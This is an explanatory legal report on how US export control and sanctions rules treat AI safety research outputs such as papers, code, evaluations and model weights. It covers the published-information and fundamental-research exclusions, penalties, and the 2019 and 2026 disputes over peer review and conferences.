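# How US export controls treat published AI safety research

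## What do US export controls cover, and how can information be an export?

US export controls are the federal rules on what people and companies may send out of the United States, to which countries and to whom. The best-known controls apply to goods such as machine tools and computer chips, but the rules also cover software and information. An engineer who emails a design abroad, or explains it to a foreign visitor, may therefore have exported it. AI safety research seeks to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure the harm they could do. Its output is almost entirely software and information.

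The main US export control rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), at parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the Act lets the agency regulate exports, keep a list of foreign persons who threaten national security or foreign policy, and change its rules without first seeking public comment. The rules can therefore change quickly. For example, a large rule on advanced chips took effect three days after BIS filed it on 16 November 2026.

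Under Section 730.3, which CustomsMobile reprints, the EAR cover in essence anything that warrants control and that no other agency controls exclusively. This includes purely civilian items, so the usual shorthand for what the EAR cover, "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses), is too narrow.

### Information as an item

An item under the EAR is a commodity (a physical good), a piece of software, or technology. *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon's technology security office, gives the EAR's definition of technology as information necessary for developing, producing, using, operating, installing or repairing an item. The information can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, manuals, speech, and whatever a person learns by looking at a machine. Information that doesn't meet this definition is outside the EAR, with a minor exception for anti-boycott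 rules. For example, a survey of public attitudes to AI doesn't meet it, because nobody needs the survey to build or run anything.

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the regulations, defines an export in two main ways. The first is any shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner", including email and file transfer. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. The second is the deemed export, which is a release of technology or source code (the form of a program that people read and edit) to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee.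 A release can happen by showing someone the code, in writing or in conversation. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

A safety team produces five kinds of thing that these definitions might reach.

| Output | What it is under the EAR | What could count as an export, if no exclusion applies |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | Technology, so far as it holds information necessary to develop, produce or use an item | Emailing a confidential draft to Toronto |
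| Code | Software | Giving a foreign engineer in the office access to the source code |
| An evaluation (a test of what a model can or will do) | A mixture: the questions and results are information, the program that runs them is software | Sending the full test to a partner institute abroad |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Technology, on the classification BIS chose in January 2025 and has since withdrawn | Copying the file to a server in Dublin |
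| Unwritten know-how | Technology in spoken form | Explaining at a whiteboard why a training run failed |

### The order of questions

BIS's *Part 732* is a 29-step guide to the regulations. For research, the steps reduce to four questions, and their order matters because a "no" to the first usually ends the inquiry.

An item is "subject to the EAR" if the Export Administration Regulations apply to it. They cover almost everything in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain enough US content or derive from particular US technology, unless section 734.3 excludes them. The exclusions that matter most to researchers are for published information (section 734.7) and for the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish (section 734.8). Others cover material taught in a university's catalogue courses and information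 in published patents.

Someone whose material falls within an exclusion has no further obligations under the EAR, except that US persons may not support certain weapons programmes (nuclear, missile, chemical or biological) or certain foreign military-intelligence work. BIS directs them to check that prohibition even when the technology is public. Even among items that are subject to the EAR, many need no licence.

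**Is it on the control list?** The Commerce Control List contains the items that BIS has singled out for control. BIS's *Part 738* describes ten categories, numbered from 0 (nuclear materials) to 9 (aerospace), each with the same five groups, including D for software and E for technology. Every entry has a control list number, or ECCN. Encryption software, for example, has the number 5D002, where 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, D for software, and the final digits fall in a range for national security controls. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips, also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the largest closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. The number placed weights under computers (4) and technology (E), not software. The rule of 19 November 2026 removed the entry, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS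 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Each entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism. The exporter looks these up in the Commerce Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons. If there is an X where the destination country and any of the listed reasons meet, the export needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for that transaction. In BIS's example, an item going to Chad needs a licence because the chart has an X under national security, even though it has none under anti-terrorism. A few entries state their own licence requirements instead of using the chart.

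Anything that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is classified as EAR99, which BIS calls a "basket" category. The Country Chart does not apply to EAR99 items, and most of them need no licence. Exporters classify their own items and bear the consequences of mistakes, though they have a right to ask BIS for a classification. BIS can also place a new item in a temporary series (0E521 for technology) while it decides on a permanent classification. Because an unlisted method may be listed later, a team that finds its method unlisted would benefit from recording the date it checked.

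The EAR contain ten general prohibitions. The first three depend on the control list. The other seven apply to everything subject to the EAR unless the text provides otherwise, so they can restrict an EAR99 item even when the chart would not. One of the seven concerns embargoed destinations, and another concerns forbidden end uses and end users. BIS names Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria as embargoed destinations.

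BIS puts countries into lettered groups to decide where particular controls and exceptions apply. Group A:4, for instance, contains the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group except China, Russia and Belarus, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*, while group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. There is also an Entity List of individual foreign organisations. Exports to them need a licence, often even for EAR99 items.

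The Entity List can make selling ordinary goods a violation. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian company that sold about $400,000 worth of polyvinyl alcohol brushes, through distributors, to two listed Chinese companies between 2021 and 2024. BIS counted 18 violations and settled for a suspended penalty of $1.7 million. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the extension that November. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. If it lapses, a team that sends unpublished work to a Chinese firm will have to check the firm's owners as well as the firm.

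**Does an exception apply?** BIS's *Part 740* defines a licence exception as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. An exporter who meets the conditions does not have to apply for the exception. In the Chad example, the entry offers an exception for shipments worth up to $5,000. The item costs $10,000, so the exporter has to check whether another exception fits and, if none does, apply for a licence. Exceptions generally do not apply to prohibitions based on the recipient, the end use or an embargo.

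### One method in two documents

For example, a team at an American AI company might describe an interpretability method, a technique for using a model's internal numbers to work out what it is computing, in an internal memo. Some months later, the company might post a preprint, a paper released before journal review, on a site where anyone can download it.

While only the memo exists, the hardest question is the first one, whether the memo contains technology. It probably does if it includes instructions that a developer would need to build or operate a model. The case is weaker if it only reports what the team saw inside one model. Suppose it does contain technology. Because the memo is in the United States, it is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. The exclusion for published information doesn't apply, because nobody has published the memo. The fundamental research exclusion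 might apply if the team intended to publish and was free to do so, but it ends once a company decides to keep the results proprietary. Suppose the company has decided to do that for now.

The team then looks for an ECCN that describes the method. If it finds one, it checks the Country Chart for every country involved, including the home countries of any foreign colleagues who will read the memo. If it finds none, the memo is EAR99, and the team can send it to the company's London office without a licence as long as no forbidden user or use is involved. But sending it to a Chinese company whose Entity List entry covers all items subject to the EAR requires a licence, and an exception is unlikely to be available.

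The preprint changes the answer to the first question. Information that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction is no longer subject to the EAR, so the listed Chinese company can read the preprint too. But this applies only to what the preprint contains. If the memo also recorded training settings or failed attempts that the authors left out, the preprint doesn't change the status of those details. An author who later answers the company's questions by email can safely repeat what is in the preprint, but adding to it is much less safe. Section 734.7 is also not retroactive, so an employee who sent the memo to that company in March made an unlicensed export, even if the preprint came out in June.

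### Penalties

Under ECRA, a person must break the rules "willfully" to be criminally liable, and the statute's text on GovInfo sets the penalty at a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The civil provision does not contain that word, so an honest mistake can still bring a civil penalty. BIS's *Penalties* gives the civil maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. That figure dates from January 2025, and eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* still listed it in August 2026.

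BIS can also deny a person's export privileges. That person may then take no part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and others may not join them in an export transaction. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the other side, and the order can last 180 days and be renewed. An AI company depends on US-origin chips and software, so a denial order would probably hurt it more than a fine.

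The largest recent fines are based on the value of the goods. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* quotes Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, on a $252 million settlement in early 2026 with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. He called it "a statutory maximum penalty", which implies shipments worth about $126 million. A research memo usually has no price, so twice its value could be close to nothing. The maximum would then be the fixed sum, which applies to each violation separately. At the current fixed sum, the 18 violations in the brush case would have allowed a fine of about $6.7 million on sales of $400,000.

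These ceilings may rise. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) told a congressional committee in February that the fines under ECRA "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". A House bill would raise the civil maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). In June, a senator introduced a bill with the same general aim, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Legislation was still pending in September, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

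### The arms and nuclear rules

Two other sets of rules can apply instead of the EAR. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover the defence articles and services on the US Munitions List and related technical data. The Energy Department's rules, at part 810 of title 10, cover technology for producing special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The EAR cover nearly everything else, but not items that either department exclusively controls. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) lists 2025 civil maximums of $1,271,078 or twice the transaction value under the ITAR provision for arms exports, and $127,973 under part 810. A BIS finding that something falls outside the EAR has no effect under either set of rules, so a team whose evaluation tests a model on weapons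 design or uranium enrichment has to check those rules separately.

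## When is a published alignment paper outside the rules?

An alignment paper that anyone can obtain and pass on is outside the EAR, regardless of who reads it or where they live. The published-information exclusion, section 734.7, can also apply to code and model weights. Its exact wording matters because alignment researchers also share a lot of work half-publicly, for example through drafts circulated for comment, invitation-only workshops and models that people must apply to download. BIS issued the section in its current form in June 2016 and has amended it three times since. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives the text as of 13 August 2026.

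### What counts as published

Paragraph (a) covers unclassified technology or software that "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Classified information therefore stays outside the exclusion even if it leaks, which could matter for a test of a model's nuclear knowledge that draws on government secrets. The information must also already be public. If a paper is due to be published on Friday, a copy sent on Monday isn't covered unless the provision for drafts applies. The only restrictions that matter are those on passing the information along. Non-disclosure agreements impose such restrictions, so a report that a thousand people have read under them is still unpublished.

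Charging money is not a restriction, so a paywalled journal article still counts as published. The paragraph includes subscriptions open to anyone who wants to "obtain or purchase" the information. The wording suggests that ordinary copyright isn't a restriction either, because nearly all paywalled articles are copyrighted and the reference to subscriptions would otherwise cover almost nothing. This inference matters for code and weights, which usually come with licences.

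The paragraph lists five channels. The words "such as" introduce the list, so other ways of reaching the public can also qualify.

| Clause | Channel | Probably qualifies | Probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Subscriptions open to any individual | A paywalled journal article | A bulletin sold only to approved clients |
| (a)(2) | Libraries and other collections open to the public | A thesis in a public library | A report in a company's internal archive |
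| (a)(3) | Unlimited distribution at a meeting generally accessible to the interested public | A talk at a workshop where anyone can register | A talk at an invitation-only retreat |
| (a)(4) | Unlimited distribution in any form, including on public websites | A preprint, a blog post or a public code repository | A shared folder with a list of permitted accounts |
| (a)(5) | Submission of material that the authors intend to make public if it is accepted | A manuscript sent to a journal's reviewer in Beijing | A memo sent to the same reviewer with no plan to publish |

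Past government guidance suggests that posting a paper is not an unlicensed export, even if the paper leaves the EAR only once it is public. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) included official questions and answers. In one, a researcher was about to report work done under a Department of Energy grant that required the department to clear the paper first. The answer was that "the transaction is not subject to the EAR", though publishing without clearance could bring penalties under other laws. By the same reasoning, a company's method counts as published even if an employee posts it without permission, though the employee may be in serious trouble over contracts and trade secrets. Whether the government could demand permission before publication is a constitutional question.

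### Drafts before publication

Clause (a)(5) lets authors send work that isn't public yet to their co-authors, and to people who edit or review for a journal, magazine, newspaper or trade publication, whether those people are American or foreign. They can also send it to researchers conducting fundamental research and to organisers of open conferences. The material can be a manuscript, a presentation, a dataset, a formula, an algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge", a phrase that seems broad enough to cover code attached to a submission.

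The authors must intend to publish the work if it is accepted, but it doesn't have to be accepted, so a rejection doesn't turn the submission into a violation. If the authors then abandon the paper for good, this exclusion no longer applies to copies they send afterwards.

Alignment researchers often share drafts in ways that don't fit the clause well. A typical draft blog post goes to a dozen or more people as an online document open for comments. No editor will accept or reject it, and most commenters aren't reviewing it for a journal. Commenters who do fundamental research fit the clause better, and the separate exclusion for fundamental research in section 734.8 may cover the draft anyway. The clause is much harder to apply to an engineer at a foreign company who reads the draft to see whether the method would help with a product.

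Warnings to other developers have the same problem. A team that finds a way around another company's safeguards will often tell that company privately before publishing. The company's security staff get the details so they can fix the fault, not as co-authors, editors or reviewers. If the company is foreign, the team would do better to rely on another ground, such as that the details aren't "technology" under the EAR or don't need a licence.

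### Preprints, talks, code and weights

Clause (a)(4) clearly covers the whole of a preprint on an open server, including the appendices and any downloadable source files. It also covers a blog post, because the section applies regardless of peer review or the quality of the work.

Whether a workshop talk counts as published depends mainly on who could have attended. A registration fee shouldn't matter, but a guest list probably does. Many alignment workshops are by invitation, and some also restrict further dissemination by asking participants not to repeat what they hear. If the organisers later post a recording, its contents are published only from then on.

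BIS's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019), which dealt with technical-standards groups whose members included Huawei, gave examples of exchanges that BIS thought fell outside section 734.7. They included presentations in non-public settings, files in a closed repository, and drafts that nobody meant to make public. Kevin Wolf, an export lawyer, took a less strict view, telling FreightWaves that most releases of technology in international standards work were "clearly published". BIS rescinded the opinion in June 2020, when it issued a separate rule for standards bodies, so nobody can rely on it now. But the phrase it applied, about restrictions on further dissemination, is still in the section, and a cautious team would assume that BIS still reads it in much the same way.

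Clause (a)(4) covers both source code and compiled code in a public repository. It doesn't cover code in a private repository, even if many researchers in the field have access, because outsiders can't get in. If a team develops its code in private and opens the repository on the day the paper comes out, the code is unpublished until that day.

Section 734.7 doesn't mention model weights. Whether weights are technology or software is debatable, but paragraph (a) covers both. Weights that anyone can download and pass on count as published. ECCN 4E091, while it existed, also did not cover open weights.

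Licence terms complicate this a little. Many open-weight licences forbid certain uses, such as building weapons, but the section is about whether people can pass the model on. A licence that forbids redistribution is a bigger problem. The developer could reply that a journal subscription often has a similar ban and still counts under clause (a)(1). That seems a decent argument, but a developer who wants certainty would be better off allowing redistribution.

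Whether a gated release counts as available to the public depends on who can get the file. If a website asks for a name and an email address and then gives everyone the file, it looks like a subscription open to any individual. If staff read each application and turn some people away, the file isn't available to the public, and each transfer to a foreign person is a potential export. A release limited to universities, or one that blocks certain countries, probably doesn't count as available to the public either. API access doesn't publish the weights, because users never receive them.

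If a safety team withholds the most dangerous parts of its results and shares them only with people it has vetted, the version it shares with them stays subject to the EAR. Publishing everything would avoid this, even though withholding may well be the responsible choice.

### The encryption exception

Paragraph (b) has a separate rule for encryption software under ECCN 5D002, which can remain subject to the EAR even after it is published. The compiled version leaves the EAR only if it is publicly available and the matching source code meets the criteria in section 742.15(b). The source code has to be public, and if it uses non-standard cryptography, the publisher has to email the government the address where it can be found.

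Export rules have treated encryption software separately since 1996, when the government moved it from the munitions list to the Commerce Control List. The 2001 Code of Federal Regulations expressly excluded it from the official guidance on publication.

This exception won't apply to most safety code. An interpretability library reads a model's internal numbers, and an evaluation program sends prompts and scores the answers. Neither is meant to keep data secret. The evaluation program may contact a model over a secure web connection, but that connection uses standard cryptography, so the published source code would be outside the EAR even under a strict classification.

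The exception is more likely to matter for tools that protect models, such as software that keeps weights encrypted so a thief can't run them, or a system that lets an outside auditor test a model without seeing its weights. A team that designs its own encryption scheme for such a tool should send the email. If the team publishes only the compiled program, without the source code, the exclusion doesn't cover that program.

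Paragraph (c) contains the section's only other exception, for files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. Those files remain subject to the EAR even when posted on the open internet. No similar exception exists for AI, but paragraph (c) is a precedent for removing one kind of file from the exclusion because of what people can do with it, and BIS could try to amend the section again to remove model weights too.

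### What stays unpublished

Publication puts only the disclosed information outside the rules, so ordinary correspondence after a paper appears can still release technology that is subject to them. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers exchanges with a foreign person in the United States or abroad.

Suppose a researcher in Singapore can't reproduce a paper's result and emails the authors for help. If they just point to the right line in the public repository, they share nothing new. Debugging advice or unpublished training settings may well reveal more than the paper did. So may a private dataset behind the paper, if someone would need it to develop or produce the model. Much of this material will be EAR99, but the authors have to check.

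One solution is for the authors to post their reply in the repository's open discussion thread, where clause (a)(4) covers it as well as the code. The employer may not want the settings online, in which case the team has to do the full analysis before sending them privately.

### Huawei reviewers at the IEEE

The exclusion is hard to apply to peer review because reviewers see manuscripts before the public does. In May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a New York-based professional society that publishes many of the field's journals, then barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. According to TechNode's *Science publisher IEEE raises ban on Huawei employees after protest* (2019), IEEE feared "severe legal implications". Its fear was understandable because giving a Huawei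 employee an unpublished manuscript containing technology subject to the EAR could amount to exporting that technology to a listed company.

Chinese scientists protested IEEE's ban on Huawei employees as peer reviewers, which lasted less than two weeks. South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees peer review process* attributes the reversal to clarification from the US government that export controls don't apply to IEEE's publishing. This is consistent with clause (a)(5), which covers domestic and foreign reviewers and has no exception for those who work for listed companies. When the clause applies, the manuscript isn't subject to the EAR, so the Entity List's licence requirements don't apply to it.

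In a new statement dated 2 June, the IEEE (2019) allowed employees of listed organisations to submit, review and edit papers and to speak at open conferences. They could join technical email lists only if the lists were open or publicly archived, and the IEEE declined to give guidance on private discussions. So a Huawei employee may review an alignment paper for a journal, but if the author describes the unpublished follow-up to that reviewer over dinner, the exclusion for published information does not cover that disclosure.

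### The 2026 conference disputes

The disputes of 2026 looked similar but involved economic sanctions, which the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers. Americans generally may not deal with anyone on OFAC's best-known list, the Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Unlike the EAR, which restrict what information and goods a person receives, sanctions can also forbid providing a service to that person. Editing a paper can be a prohibited service even if every word of it is already public, so section 734.7 is no defence.

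On 23 March, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published a handbook that explicitly tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to an OFAC search tool that covers much more than the SDN list. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) notes that the tool's entries included the Chinese AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Two days later, the China Computer Federation urged Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers. China's largest association of scientists then announced a boycott, as The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported.

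NeurIPS gave way on 27 March, a date that comes from The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and admitted that the link covered far more restrictions than it had to follow. The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars SDNs and anyone the conference reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. It accepts institutions that OFAC lists only in "Non-SDN" categories. (The policy also places OFAC in the State Department, which is wrong.)

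The EAR did not require the original ban, because Huawei's place on the Entity List limits what others may send to the company, and a Huawei author who submits a paper to NeurIPS is sending information from it. The 2019 episode had already settled that ordinary peer review falls within the exclusion.

At another conference, ICLR, sanctions law reportedly led the organisers to reject a paper that was already public. The evidence for the rejection is thin, because Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* relies on a social-media post. It reports that the organisers accepted the paper for a talk in January 2026 and rejected it on 18 April because of its authors' institute. There is firmer evidence that the talk was planned, since ICLR's website listed the paper, *cadrille* by Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues, as a talk. The preprint, posted in May 2025, lists most of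 its authors as affiliated with the AIRI Institute in Russia. The U.S. Treasury had designated an organisation called the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in August 2024 for operating in Russia's technology sector. Machine Heart identifies the institute as a body of the Russian Academy of Sciences, which seems to be a mix-up.

The paper describes a way to reconstruct computer-aided designs from images, text and other inputs. It had been outside the EAR under section 734.7 since the preprint was posted for anyone in the world to read. If the report is right, ICLR rejected the paper because of whom the conference would be serving. Machine Heart also quotes a Russian researcher who said that sanctions had affected several Russian teams since NeurIPS 2025.

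It is less clear that sanctions law forbids peer review than the conferences' policies suggest. In 2003 OFAC ruled that American publishers could not even correct the grammar of papers from embargoed countries. The following April it reversed itself for the IEEE, allowing it to copy-edit and peer-review papers in its usual way for authors in Iran, Cuba, Sudan and Libya, according to The Scientist's *US reverses journal embargo*. Guidance quoted in Sanction Law's *OFAC Issues Guidance on Publishing Activities* allows reviewers to decide whether to publish a finished article as it stands, but requires a licence to return it with suggestions unless some other authorisation applies. Under that guidance, a conference might be able to accept a sanctioned institute's paper if it sent the authors no comments. But OFAC was writing about sanctioned countries, and a conference would be taking a risk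 if it assumed the same for a designated Russian institute. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor in London, said to The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have told researchers whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

OFAC has issued a standing licence for publishing activities involving Iran. eCFR's *§ 560.538 Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing* allows Americans to collaborate on written publications and edit them substantively. It excludes the Iranian government, but not academic and research institutions or their staff, so an American alignment researcher could write a paper with a colleague at a university in Tehran. But the licence doesn't cover the development of technology that the EAR specifically control, or exports to certain end users restricted under the EAR. The co-authors would still have to check that what they exchange while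 writing falls within section 734.7 or another exclusion, or otherwise needs no BIS licence.

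## Does unpublished work at a company count as fundamental research?

It can, but only if the researchers intend to publish the work and the company has left them free to do so. If a manager can still decide to keep a result secret, the result is probably subject to the EAR until the manager clears it. Apart from its provision for drafts, the published-information exclusion (section 734.7) covers only what is already public. The fundamental research exclusion (section 734.8) can apply before anyone writes a paper, but it grew out of a Cold War policy on university science and is awkward to apply to companies.

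### From Directive 189 to section 734.8

In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet bloc was strengthening its armed forces with American technology, some of it from universities. A National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell, concluded in 1982 that much technology had reached the Soviet Union but that open science had contributed little. The Reagan administration responded in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Agencies were to classify research if national security required control, and to consider doing so before awarding a grant.

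The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from "industrial development, design, production, and product utilization". It applied only to federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, so the directive itself does not protect alignment research that a company funds on its own.

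The protection had limits even for universities. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. One obvious gap is that the directive allows restrictions on unclassified research if they are in "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control laws. But Rice (2001), in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*, confirmed as national security adviser that the policy remained in effect while the new administration reviewed its export controls.

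The EAR adopted the directive's idea and extended it to companies. Until 2016, section 734.8 had separate paragraphs for universities, federal laboratories and businesses. The "Corporate research" paragraph in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) counted a company's work as fundamental "at such time and to the extent that" its researchers were free to publish without restriction or delay based on proprietary concerns or national security controls.

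BIS replaced these paragraphs with a single test in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which it said was not meant to change the section's scope. It had suggested the phrase "non-proprietary research", but twenty commenters objected, mostly because they found it vague. Thirty-two objected that the proposed section covered only technology, so BIS added software. This matters to alignment teams because so much of their output is code. BIS also left out the words "or delay" after a commenter pointed out that papers are often delayed for reasons unrelated to their sensitivity.

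### The current test

The section's present text is on the agency's website as BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics that meets two conditions:

- Its results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community".
- The researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons".

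To qualify for the exclusion, the particular technology or software must meet the definition of fundamental research and also be intended for publication. It counts as intended for publication only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish it without restriction. A result that a team could publish but has no plan to publish therefore falls outside the exclusion.

The word "ordinarily" is ambiguous, because BIS doesn't specify whether to look at the field, the company or the project. The choice matters because a given company may publish very little even though alignment researchers as a group publish a great deal. An older official answer, in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011), depended on "the actual and intended openness of research results", which suggests that the project matters most.

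BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treat research intended for publication as fundamental even if no journal accepts the paper. The fundamental research exclusion also covers information that arises during the research, so a team can discuss unfinished results that it plans to publish. Failed experiments are a harder case because often nobody intends to write them up, even though nobody has decided to keep them secret. On a literal reading, the exclusion doesn't cover them.

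### Which reviews are compatible with it

Many institutions review papers before release. Paragraph (b) lists three kinds of review that do not affect the exclusion, and its notes cover government controls. BIS published answers to frequently asked questions with the 2016 rule, under the same title, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). The paragraph, its notes and these answers together give roughly the following results.

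| What the reviewer can do | Is the result still excluded from the EAR? |
|---|---|
| Hold the paper briefly so that someone can file a patent | Yes |
| Take out confidential information that the sponsor gave the researchers | Yes, except for what the reviewer takes out |
| Apply a federal laboratory's own release system to its scientists' work | Yes, if the review stays within that system |
| Decide whether to keep the new result as a trade secret | No, until the reviewer clears it |
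| Refuse publication on behalf of a US agency that funds the work | Yes, once the researchers have met the agency's conditions and are free to publish |
| Correct errors and improve the writing | Probably, though paragraph (b) doesn't list this |
| Withhold the result because criminals could misuse it | Probably not, until the reviewer clears it |

The last row matters most to safety teams. If a company reviews research for dangerous content, it is risky to assume that the research still counts as fundamental, even if the reviewers rarely remove anything. Researchers could argue that they still meet the definition, because a review for misuse may have neither a proprietary nor a national security reason. But paragraph (b) requires that they be free to publish "without restriction", whatever the reason for the restriction. The BIS FAQs also treat material that an investigator voluntarily removes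 "because of security concerns" as subject to the EAR.

### Inputs and later changes of mind

The exclusion covers what research produces, but not controlled material used in the research. Under Note 1 to paragraph (a), technology or software that the EAR already cover stays covered when someone gives it to researchers for a project. The BIS FAQs give the example of a British and American university project on the Marburg virus. The researchers could discuss their methods and results freely, but needed a licence to send virus samples to the British university.

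Unreleased model weights raise a similar problem. Suppose an AI company lends its weights to a university so a group there can look for signs of deception. The group's findings may be fundamental research, but using the weights in that research doesn't make the weights themselves fundamental research. The company has to check whether it can release them to each foreign person involved. The transfer would be outside the EAR if the company allowed the university to publish everything it supplied, but few companies would agree to this for their best model. A group that studies an open-weight model avoids the problem, since the weights are already published.

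Technology or software can also lose the exclusion. Under Note 2 to paragraph (a), it becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep it restricted or proprietary. Suppose a team plans to publish a method for getting past a model's safeguards, is free to do so, and describes it to a colleague in Toronto in March. In May the team decides that the most effective prompts are too dangerous to publish. The March conversation remains lawful because, according to the BIS FAQs, such a decision isn't retroactive. The rest of the paper keeps the exclusion, but if the prompts count as technology or software, the team has to check the rules from May onward before sending them abroad or showing them to a foreign person in its own office.

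A result can also qualify as fundamental research once a restriction expires or the company lifts it, and from then on it is treated that way. A company's research can therefore become subject to the EAR, or stop being subject to it, without any change to its content, so the dates of these decisions are worth recording.

### A university alignment group

A university group has the easiest case. BIS presumes that research at an accredited American university is fundamental unless the facts show otherwise. A foreign graduate student can work on a project without a licence if the group plans to publish, the group has accepted no restrictions, and any information released to the researchers is also meant for publication. In an example from the BIS FAQs, a professor who wants to tell a visiting Chinese scientist about unpublished results in advanced ceramics probably needs no licence. But BIS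 adds that the professor should assume someone will later debrief the visitor about "anything of potential military value".

Research groups usually lose the fundamental research exclusion because of sponsorship terms. A group funded by an AI company keeps the exclusion if the company may remove only its own confidential information before publication. The group loses it if the company may also consider whether to keep the group's new results as trade secrets, even if doing so would require the researchers' voluntary cooperation.

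The restriction can be in an agreement outside the main contract. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* warns staff about "side deals", such as a confidentiality agreement between the lead researcher and the sponsor that the university never sees. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* tells staff that signing any non-disclosure agreement related to research would bring the research under export controls. That seems stricter than section 734.8, which is compatible with an agreement that protects only what the sponsor supplied. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* says the outcome depends on the agreement's specific terms, which is probably the better view.

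### An interpretability team whose papers pass internal review

Suppose a team at an AI company studies how its models represent their goals. The team publishes most of its findings, but the company must approve every paper and sometimes refuses because a result would help competitors.

Work done at a company can count as fundamental research. The BIS FAQs list industry among the places where people do such research. Under the FAQs, whether work qualifies depends on "the intent and freedom to publish". The most relevant guidance concerns a scientist in a corporation's basic-research laboratory who studies high-powered lasers and wants to compare results with a colleague from Vietnam. The company must review the results before publication. If it reviews them solely to protect patents or information it gave the scientist, the work may be fundamental research. If it reviews them so that it can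 withhold them, the results are subject to the EAR.

BIS told the laser scientist "You probably do need a license" in the 2011 version and changed this to "You may need a license" in the 2016 version. The change probably doesn't help companies much, because the test in the rest of the answer is essentially the same. The newer wording is more accurate, since plenty of technology subject to the EAR needs no licence.

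Under this guidance, the interpretability team's results are subject to the EAR until the company approves them for publication. Once the team is free to publish everything it wants to share, and intends to publish it, the results are excluded even before the paper is out. The exclusion therefore doesn't cover the beginning of a project, when researchers talk to each other most.

A company could probably make a much stronger case that its unpublished work is fundamental research by stating in writing, at the start of a project, that the team may publish its results and that reviewers will look only for patentable inventions and information the company supplied. The company would also have to follow this policy, because it would be poor evidence of freedom to publish if managers kept blocking papers for competitive reasons.

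Even then, the text leaves company labs uncertain on several points.

**Is an employer a "sponsor"?** Paragraph (b) allows a "sponsor of research" to check for its own confidential information. The old rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), expressly allowed a company to do this with its own researchers' work, but BIS deleted that provision in 2016. The laser answer in the FAQ calls the employer "your sponsor", so BIS most likely still allows it. However, a company is relying on the FAQ for this, not on the text of the regulation.

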